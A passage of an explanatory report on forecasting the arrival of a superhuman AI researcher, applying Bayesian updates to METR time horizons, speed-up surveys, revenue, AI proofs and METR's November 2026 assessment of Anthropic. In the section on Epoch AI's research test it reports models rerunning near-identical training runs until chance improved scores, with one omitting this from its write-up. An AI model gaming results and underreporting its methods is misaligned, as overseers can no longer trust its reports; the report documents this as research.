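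If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind the test, which would delay a SAR without ruling it out this decade. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months is a short period, though, and one objection Naam discusses is that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

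METR's own results also show that models are weaker outside checkable tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard expected of an employee.

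A forecaster can account for these doubts when assigning probabilities for the next result. Suppose METR publishes its longest horizon again in November 2027. It would rise from 27 hours to about 270 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or to about 90 if it doubled every seven months. This table uses invented probabilities for a person who starts at 30%.

| Longest horizon in November 2027 | Probability if a SAR arrives before 2029 | Probability if it doesn't | Ratio | New credence |
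|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 hours | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 60 to 150 hours | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 150 to 400 hours | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 44% |
| Over 400 hours | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 56% |

On these numbers, a stall would divide the odds by five, while a continuation of the present trend would less than double them. A SAR would almost certainly have a long horizon on software tasks, so a short horizon is strong evidence against one arriving soon. But many people who expect a SAR much later also expect scores on checkable tasks to keep rising.

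New results can cast doubt on a forecast soon after it is made. On January 14, 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The next month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too conservative.

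The 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model. Cotra gave more weight to the individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. In November METR reported up to 27 hours, close to the January median, but on a harder set of tasks. Whether Cotra's first forecast was right depends on which set is used, so a forecaster needs to choose the set in advance.

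### How much faster engineers work

The speed-up that AI gives to a company's engineers is more closely related to a SAR than test scores are. Using it also avoids having to estimate how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, which nobody knows. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring forward the arrival of an Automated Coder by about six months.

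Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore extrapolate the speed-up instead. They subtract 1 from it, since a speed-up of 1x means no gain, and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present speed-up of 2x, a five-month doubling time, and a speed-up of 20x for an Automated Coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

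The starting speed-up is in dispute. A METR study published in February 2026 found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x in an internal survey in April. With the other two numbers unchanged, raising the starting speed-up from 1.2x to 4x moves the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder from May 2029 to September 2027.

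Self-reports may be more useful for estimating how fast a speed-up is growing than how large it is. According to Lifland and colleagues, the speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. If the employees always exaggerate by a similar amount, the rise is still real. But if they became more enthusiastic during those months, their enthusiasm accounts for some of the reported growth. By November they were informally reporting about 12x, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. That month, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This finding concerns the same company and period as the self-reports, so treating the two as independent would be double counting.

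Engineers can also work much faster without research speeding up as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers who write code faster and run more experiments, but warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with those gains. Choosing what to investigate and waiting for experiments to finish still take time.

OpenAI's more detailed figures from November vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a trained model. The two-to-four-hour research tasks are much shorter than METR's 27-hour horizon at about the same success rate.

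A controlled trial would give better evidence than a survey about whether a SAR will arrive before 2029. Suppose Anthropic's engineers report in a survey next year that AI speeds up their work 20x. A forecaster might give this a 0.8 chance if a SAR is coming before 2029 and a 0.5 chance if it isn't, since enthusiastic staff could report it either way, for a likelihood ratio of 1.6. If a trial that randomly assigned work to be done with or without AI found the same speed-up, the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.05, for a ratio of 8.

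### Revenue

Revenue is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, and the company's total revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. According to Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, about twelve times what it was a year earlier. But quarter-over-quarter growth had slowed from 144% to 47%, and four quarters at 47% would multiply revenue by less than five.

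Neither fast nor slowing revenue growth distinguishes well between the hypotheses. Coding assistants that still need human supervision could earn hundreds of billions of dollars, so fast growth is likely even if a SAR is decades away. Growth could also slow because a company runs short of chips or a competitor cuts its prices, while the company's internal models keep improving. A likelihood ratio between 0.8 and 1.3 seems about right for a year's revenue, unless the revenue exceeds what supervised tools could plausibly earn.

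Lifland and colleagues made three separate forecasts of when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on time horizons, speed-up and revenue, and got similar dates. They found this somewhat encouraging, and the agreement does make it less likely that a flaw in one measure has distorted the forecast. But the same models raised all three measures, and each forecast depends on a recent trend continuing. If something such as a shortage of chips slows progress on all three measures, all three forecasts will be wrong.

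### Proofs of open problems

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had not expected AI to have an even chance of solving such a problem until 2050.

The likelihood ratio depends on how probable the result was under each hypothesis, not just on how surprising it was. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster would have given proofs like these a 10% chance if a SAR was coming before 2029 and a 3% chance if it wasn't. The proofs were improbable either way, but the ratio is 3.3, which would raise a 30% credence in a SAR before 2029 to 59%. The same proofs would give a far higher ratio against the claim that AI can only recombine what people have already written.

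But the 3% may be too low, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from each success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A person who expected AI to master checkable work first and research much later might have given the proofs a 7% chance. The ratio would then be 1.4, and the credence would rise only to 38%.

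Several famous proofs in two months also shouldn't count as independent results. Once one model has solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, another proof by a similar model is much less surprising under either hypothesis.

### Tests of research that models failed

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI directly on the work that a SAR would do. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would review a conference submission.

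The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They spent less than half their model budget. An AI reviewer had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

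Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that is unlikely to explain scores this low. The small number of papers is a bigger limitation.

Epoch AI set a more exact target in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used for AI.

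GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 itself called fishing. Sol left these repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 gave them only a brief mention.

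Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra scored highest, with a method based partly on the paper's, but still did not match the original result. This suggests the models have trouble carrying out a research idea, not just thinking of one.

These failures are only weak evidence against a SAR before 2029, because the models of mid-2026 would probably fail such tests even if one arrives in late 2028. A forecaster might give failure in Epoch AI's test a 0.8 chance if a SAR is coming before 2029 and a 0.95 chance if it isn't. The ratio of these chances is 0.84, which lowers a credence of 56% to 52%. Success would have had a 0.2 chance in the first case and a 0.05 chance in the second, a ratio of 4, which would have raised the credence to 84%. The same failure in late 2028 would be close to decisive evidence against a SAR before 2029.

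The two tests also overlap, because both used GPT-5.6 Sol and both found that agents could do much of the engineering but were poor at recognising when an approach had failed. Whichever test is counted second should therefore get a likelihood ratio closer to 1, perhaps 0.95, which would lower the forecast from 52% to 51%.

### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

On August 20, 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published an unusually complete account of how he updated his forecast. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives his probabilities for AI that could fully automate AI research, a milestone close to a SAR. The last column shows the likelihood ratio that each change implies.

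| Full automation of AI research | At the start of 2025 | In August 2025 | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | about 15% | 0.53 |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% | 0.82 |

The evidence counted much more heavily against very early dates than against the few years after them. Greenblatt's probability for 2029 through 2032 rose from 25% to 30%.

Evidence that AI progress has sped up can lower the probability of an early arrival if even faster progress had seemed plausible. In 2025, time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days over the longer run. But Greenblatt had thought it plausible that companies would greatly expand reinforcement learning and reach a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, up from 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Because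 this was well short of eight hours, it was evidence against the hypothesis of very fast progress.

Greenblatt gave two main reasons for his lower number. First, AI would have to handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and he gave that only about a 25% chance. The length of tasks AI can handle would have to double every 96 days, and he expected it to double about every 170. Second, he thought an AI that could do month-long test tasks would still be some way from automating research. His median estimate for the gap between such an AI and the automation of research engineering alone was around two years.

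A reader asked whether this was too large an update from one release. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run while still developing stronger models. If so, a modest score was fairly likely even under the fast hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio should have been closer to 1. Greenblatt based his case on all of 2025 as well as GPT-5, which partly answers the objection.

Progress since then has been faster than Greenblatt expected. With a doubling every 170 days, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5's level to about 15 hours by METR's November 2026 update, but the best public models reached up to 27 hours, on harder tasks. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much closer to the 96 days he thought unlikely than to the 170 he expected. Other forecasters have moved to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028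 in April 2026, and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and then to January 2030.

The 2025 update may still have been reasonable on the evidence at the time. Someone who made it should now reverse part of it, because the new horizons undermine the first of Greenblatt's two reasons. They provide much less evidence about the second, the gap between doing long test tasks and doing research. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI found are evidence that this gap still exists.

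## A worked case: the November 2026 report on research speed at Anthropic

Tests like these are indirect evidence about a SAR. It is more direct to measure, inside an AI company, how much AI is speeding up the development of its next models. METR did this at Anthropic and published its findings on November 5, 2026. Five days later, mainly because of those findings, the AI Futures Project moved its expected date for a SAR into 2027. Most of the evidence behind the findings is secret.

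### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

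The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows the score rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

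The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only the error in each model's score. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of the test tasks. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fit the data about equally well.

The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would mean 1.9 overstates the change. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that including them distorts the comparison. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, and a slow baseline inflates the ratio. If its normal rate had been 18 points a year instead of 15, the ratio would be 1.6 rather than 1.9.

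Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate, because the newer ones' scores don't fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that someone who looks only at public models could see that pattern. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

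### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. If AI is responsible, better AI should speed up research further, and progress could keep accelerating. An acceleration that came only from hiring more people would not create this feedback loop.

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

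People were still directing the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". A SAR would have to do all of the work. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

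### Weighing evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and could disclose whether a finding depended on redacted material. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and the grounds for ruling out computing power as the cause. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

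Readers haven't seen the evidence, but they can assign a likelihood ratio to the fact that METR saw it and reached this conclusion. The ratio is the probability that METR would report a large acceleration due to AI if there was one, divided by the probability that it would report one if there wasn't.

The chance of a mistaken report limits how high this ratio can go. Suppose the hidden data, correctly interpreted, favours a large acceleration by 1,000 to 1. If METR had a 5% chance of reporting a large acceleration where none existed, the ratio for an outside reader still couldn't exceed 20 (1 divided by 0.05). The hidden data is probably much less decisive than 1,000 to 1, because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

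Deliberate deception by METR is the least likely source of error. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to check their scientific judgement. The redactions prevent most of that checking.

A more realistic worry is that METR saw a skewed selection of evidence. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had reached no conclusion on that question, which has little bearing on how fast the models were improving.

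METR also has ties to the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, but this requirement does not cover friendships or shared offices.

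METR took no payment for this assessment, but it had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Gyges is mainly concerned with whether METR can restrain Anthropic, but a forecaster needs to know which way any bias would push the estimate. Here the incentives conflict. Anthropic had just made a securities filing, and fast progress may appeal to investors. But the company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at twice the earlier rate, which is a reason to prefer a lower number.

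In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version of that report gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion.

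METR is therefore willing to contradict Anthropic. But each time it disagreed, it argued that AI might be speeding up research more than the company had allowed for, so its record is less reassuring about overestimates of the speedup. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which helps, because people are less likely to misread data in favour of something they didn't expect.

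The redactions are almost neutral evidence, because a company would want to hide details of its training methods whether AI had sped up its research by 1.2x or by 2x.

### From METR's figures to a date

Lifland and colleagues published their response on November 10 and warned that they might have made modelling errors because they had hurried. They first estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's figures give the same number. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI's share alone would raise the rate to about 1.7 times its old level.

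The result depends heavily on both inputs. The next table repeats the calculation with other figures that METR considered plausible or obtained from other analyses, and with a smaller share for AI.

| Overall acceleration | If AI causes 50% of it | If AI causes 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 3x | 2x | 2.6x |

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Three of the four figures in the top two rows are within that range, and the other is just above it. So whether METR's findings are surprising depends on how much weight a reader gives the central figures, and much of the support for those figures is hidden.

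An acceleration of 1.7x is also a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, shows why by working backwards from a doubling of overall progress:

1. Progress comes from computing power and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit a year and computing power still does, algorithms must contribute three units to raise the total from two to four. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times the old rate.
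2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore speed up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace for several months takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the old amount.

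The 12x speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported agrees well with Cotra's estimate. But they reported it by voting with emoji in Slack polls, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

The AI Futures Project's own model simulates many possible futures, each with different settings. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November.

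Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the 1.7x estimate. This applies Bayes' rule by discarding the runs that don't fit the observation. If 300 of 10,000 runs match, the forecast comes from those 300 alone. In the matching runs, the median date for a SAR was February 2027.

That date is so early partly because, in the typical matching run, AI's research taste had already reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. The research tests that Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI ran this year are some evidence against that, because the models often failed to recognise when an approach wasn't working. Anthropic's internal models may be better. When Lifland and colleagues also required runs to match an acceleration of 1.2x in May, the dates moved later, because runs that matched only the November figure typically had faster growth.

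They compared the filtered model with simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7x in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste, improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty is treated |
| Research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027, depending on the starting data |
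| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Most of the simpler methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. The staff reports could be exaggerated, which would make the mid-2028 date too early. The last two methods in the table extrapolate from Anthropic's own reports, so rejecting METR's 80% guess would not change their dates. But all five methods depend on information from a single company.

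Lifland and colleagues judged overall that a SAR would probably arrive sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, but they did not adopt February 2027 as their forecast. They also looked for mistakes in the model's settings and structure that could explain why it had given the evidence such a low probability, and reached no firm conclusion.

### Three explanations for a surprise

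A filtered model can't reveal that the model itself is wrong. Filtering picks the runs that best match the new observation and then trusts what those runs predict next, even if they match it for the wrong reason. A forecaster who gets a result that their model called very unlikely has to consider three explanations:

- **The world is on one of the model's fast paths.** The model is sound, and an outcome that it gave less than 4% has happened.
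- **The model was wrong.** AI really has sped up research this much, but the model misjudged how that happens.
- **The measurement misleads.** AI has sped up research by much less than 1.7x.

These explanations lead to different dates. If the model is sound, a SAR could be only months away. If the model is wrong, the date depends on what the mistake is. For example, good coding agents with little research taste might speed up research more than the model assumed. A SAR could then still be several years away, even with an acceleration of 1.7x. If the measurement is misleading, the August forecast needs little change.

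All the inputs in this example except the 4% are invented. Before METR's report, a forecaster is 75% confident that the model is sound. An acceleration of at least 1.7x has a 4% chance if the model is sound and a 20% chance if it is wrong. The prior probability of an acceleration that large is therefore 3% with a sound model (0.75 × 0.04) and 5% with a wrong one (0.25 × 0.20). The other 92% is on a smaller acceleration.

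If the acceleration is real, the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall by half, from 75% to about 38%, because 3% is three-eighths of the combined 8%. The filtered forecast still treats the model as certain.

The forecaster must also allow for error by METR. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of publishing findings like these if the large acceleration was real, and a 5% chance if it wasn't. We multiply each prior by the matching chance:

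- sound model, fast path: 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.018
- wrong model, large acceleration: 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030
- misleading measurement: 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.046

These add up to 0.094, and dividing each by that total gives 19%, 32% and 49%. Suppose the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 is 90% on the model's fast path, 40% if the model was wrong, and 10% if the measurement is misleading. The weighted average is then 35%, up from 14% before the report. The next table repeats the calculation for readers who trust METR more or less.

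| Chance of findings like these if the large acceleration isn't real | Sound model, fast path | Wrong model | Misleading measurement | SAR by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34% | 57% | 9% | 54% |
| 2% | 27% | 45% | 28% | 45% |
| 5% | 19% | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| 10% | 13% | 21% | 66% | 27% |

A reader who trusts METR strongly and one who is wary of it both move far from 14%, but they end up on opposite sides of 50%. The published figures alone could justify a 5% or 10% chance of error, since other analyses that fit about equally well gave much smaller accelerations. A chance of error below 1% makes sense only if the reader is confident that the hidden evidence is strong and that METR interpreted it well.

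The wrong-model explanation is more probable than the fast path in every row, because the result was five times as likely if the model was wrong. A forecaster who was 95% sure of the model in August would find the fast path more probable, but that much confidence would be hard to justify for a model of something that has never happened.

### How other forecasters read the findings

Commentators who read the same assessment drew very different conclusions.

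| Source | View of METR's findings | What follows for timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | The biggest single reason for their update | A SAR will probably arrive in 2027 |
| Cotra | The most important news about AI risk in a couple of years | A naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year |
| Mowshowitz | Unsurprising, and worth only a minor update | A SAR in 2027 is less than 50% likely, but not far below |
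| Lorica | Significant despite its limits | No date |
| Brinsa | Very uncertain, with too much of the evidence hidden | No date |

Mowshowitz expects something close to the AI Futures Project's forecast, but the report barely changed his mind. He had already counted much of this evidence, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5x or more. For someone who believed that estimate, METR's findings were fairly predictable, so their likelihood ratio was much closer to 1. He thinks others should have updated months ago.

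Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He points out that past measurements are noisy and that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a long way. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

More sceptical readers accept that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic but doubt how much can be inferred from it. Brinsa contrasts the 12x that staff reported for their own work with the roughly 2x that METR found for the models. Brinsa also notes that the evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers, whereas a researcher still has to decide what to try next. This second point is a reason to doubt extrapolations from 2x to a SAR, even if METR's measurement is exactly right.

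Erdil was still doubtful three weeks after the report, giving about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Those are odds of 1 to 4 and better than 1 to 1, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of a little over 4 would bring Erdil above 50% too.

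Anthropic's scores over the next year could provide some of that evidence. If AI is driving the acceleration and keeps improving, AECI should rise by more than 29 points a year. If hiring or a slow baseline explains most of the change, the rate should level off or fall. A fall in the rate would be harder to interpret than a rise, because Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks in the index. METR would need harder tests to tell a real slowdown from one caused by scores nearing the maximum.

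## Checking that beliefs change consistently over time

A forecaster who has updated on several results can check whether the changes are consistent with each other before knowing when superintelligence will arrive. The check relies on conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's credence must equal the average of the credences the forecaster might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each one is.

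The derivation takes two lines. Let H be the hypothesis and E the evidence. Either E turns up or it doesn't, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The second line is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by its chance.

The forecaster who gave a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 30% chance of arriving before 2029 was about to see a model attempt a month-long research project. The model had a 60% chance of success if a SAR was coming by then and a 20% chance if it wasn't, so its overall chance of success was 32%. Success would raise the forecaster's credence to 56%, and failure would lower it to 18%. Weighted by their probabilities of 32% and 68%, these two credences average 30%, which is the credence the forecaster started with.

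Now suppose the forecaster says that success would raise their credence to 56% but failure would leave it at 30%, because the project might have been badly chosen. The average is then 38%, not the 30% they hold today. They have to let failure count against a SAR, let success count for less, or start with a higher credence.

Nobody can consistently plan to move their beliefs in the same direction whatever happens. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), illustrates this mistake with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that accusers treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, since witches pretend to be virtuous. People can make the same mistake about AI. One person takes a strong new model as a sign that superintelligence is close, and a weak one as a sign that the company is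 hiding something better. Another decides that any problem AI solves was easy, and that any problem it fails to solve shows it can't reason.

### Expecting to become more worried

The rule applies to the average change, so the direction of the next change can be quite predictable. The forecaster above has a 68% chance of moving down by 12 points and a 32% chance of moving up by 26, so the more likely small drop balances the less likely large rise.

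The forecaster can also expect the test to move their credence towards the truth. Their average credence after the test is 41% if a SAR is coming before 2029 and 25% if it isn't. Since they don't know which case they are in, their expected credence is the average of these two figures, weighted by 30% and 70%, which is again 30%.

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the rule to work out how much more worried about AI a person can expect to become. A person should never give more than a 50% chance to their credence later doubling, or more than a 10% chance to its rising tenfold. Suppose someone at 2% gave a 60% chance to later being at 4% or higher. Even if their credence dropped to zero in every other case, the average would be at least 2.4%, above the 2% they started with. In general, the chance of a credence growing by a factor of k is at most 1/k. The same limit applies to doubt,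 so someone who is 99% sure can give at most a 10% chance to ever falling to 90%.

Carlsmith was writing about the risk of a catastrophe from AI, but the same limits apply to forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose a sceptic gives superintelligence by 2035 a 2% chance. They would raise this to 30% if an AI company ran its research for three months without human researchers, and they think there is a 25% chance of that happening by the end of 2028. Those last two numbers imply a chance of at least 7.5% today (25% of 30%), so the sceptic has to raise the 2% or lower at least one of the other two.

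Carlsmith thinks people make this mistake because distant AI feels abstract. His example was GPT-6, which was then still years away. Someone might give it an 80% chance of being frighteningly capable, and expect to put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. Their credence in catastrophe today should then be 42%, but with no such system in front of them, they might say 10%.

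He had made a similar error. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that the kind of advanced AI that could cause one would be developed. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that when he saw them, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

A person should sometimes expect to move away from what they think is true. Carlsmith credits an example to the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. You have an 80% chance of passing the first mile without seeing the sign, after which your credence in dying will be 10%, although you will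 still expect to survive. Someone is in a similar position if they think AI will probably automate coding but probably won't go on to superintelligence soon afterwards. They can expect to become a little more worried, but not to go from 8% to 50%.

The argument also depends on trusting one's later judgment. A person who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but this gives them no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self about AI, because he will have seen more by then. He also warns against staying near an old number for the sake of consistency. If the old number was wrong, it is better to admit it and change the estimate, even if such a large change would have seemed very unlikely under the old number.

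### A year without arrival

Time passing is evidence too. If superintelligence has not arrived by a certain date, the new credence that it will arrive by some later date is

(old credence by the later date − old credence by now) / (1 − old credence by now)

The table below shows the forecasts of the two invented forecasters from the beginning of the report, before and after a 2027 in which superintelligence doesn't arrive and they learn nothing else. The medians are based on the assumption that each forecaster spreads probability evenly between the dates listed.

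| Credence that it has arrived | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2028 | 20% | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| by the end of 2029 | 30% | 24% | 5% | 4% |
| by the end of 2034 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 49.5% |
| by the end of 2044 | 65% | 62% | 90% | 90% |
| Median date | end of 2034 | August 2037 | end of 2034 | February 2035 |

A's probability of arrival by the end of 2029 falls from 30% to (30 − 8)/(100 − 8), or 24%. B's hardly changes, because B had given 2027 only a 1% chance. A real year also brings other news, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 would bring A back to 30%.

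The last row behaves differently from the others because a median date can shift predictably. In December 2026, A is 92% sure that 2027 will pass without superintelligence, in which case, without other news, the median will move 2.7 years later. In the remaining 8% of cases, superintelligence arrives in 2027, about seven and a half years before the old median. On average, A should expect the median to move almost two years later. This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, which applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as arrival by the end of 2034. A's expected credence in that event is still 50%.

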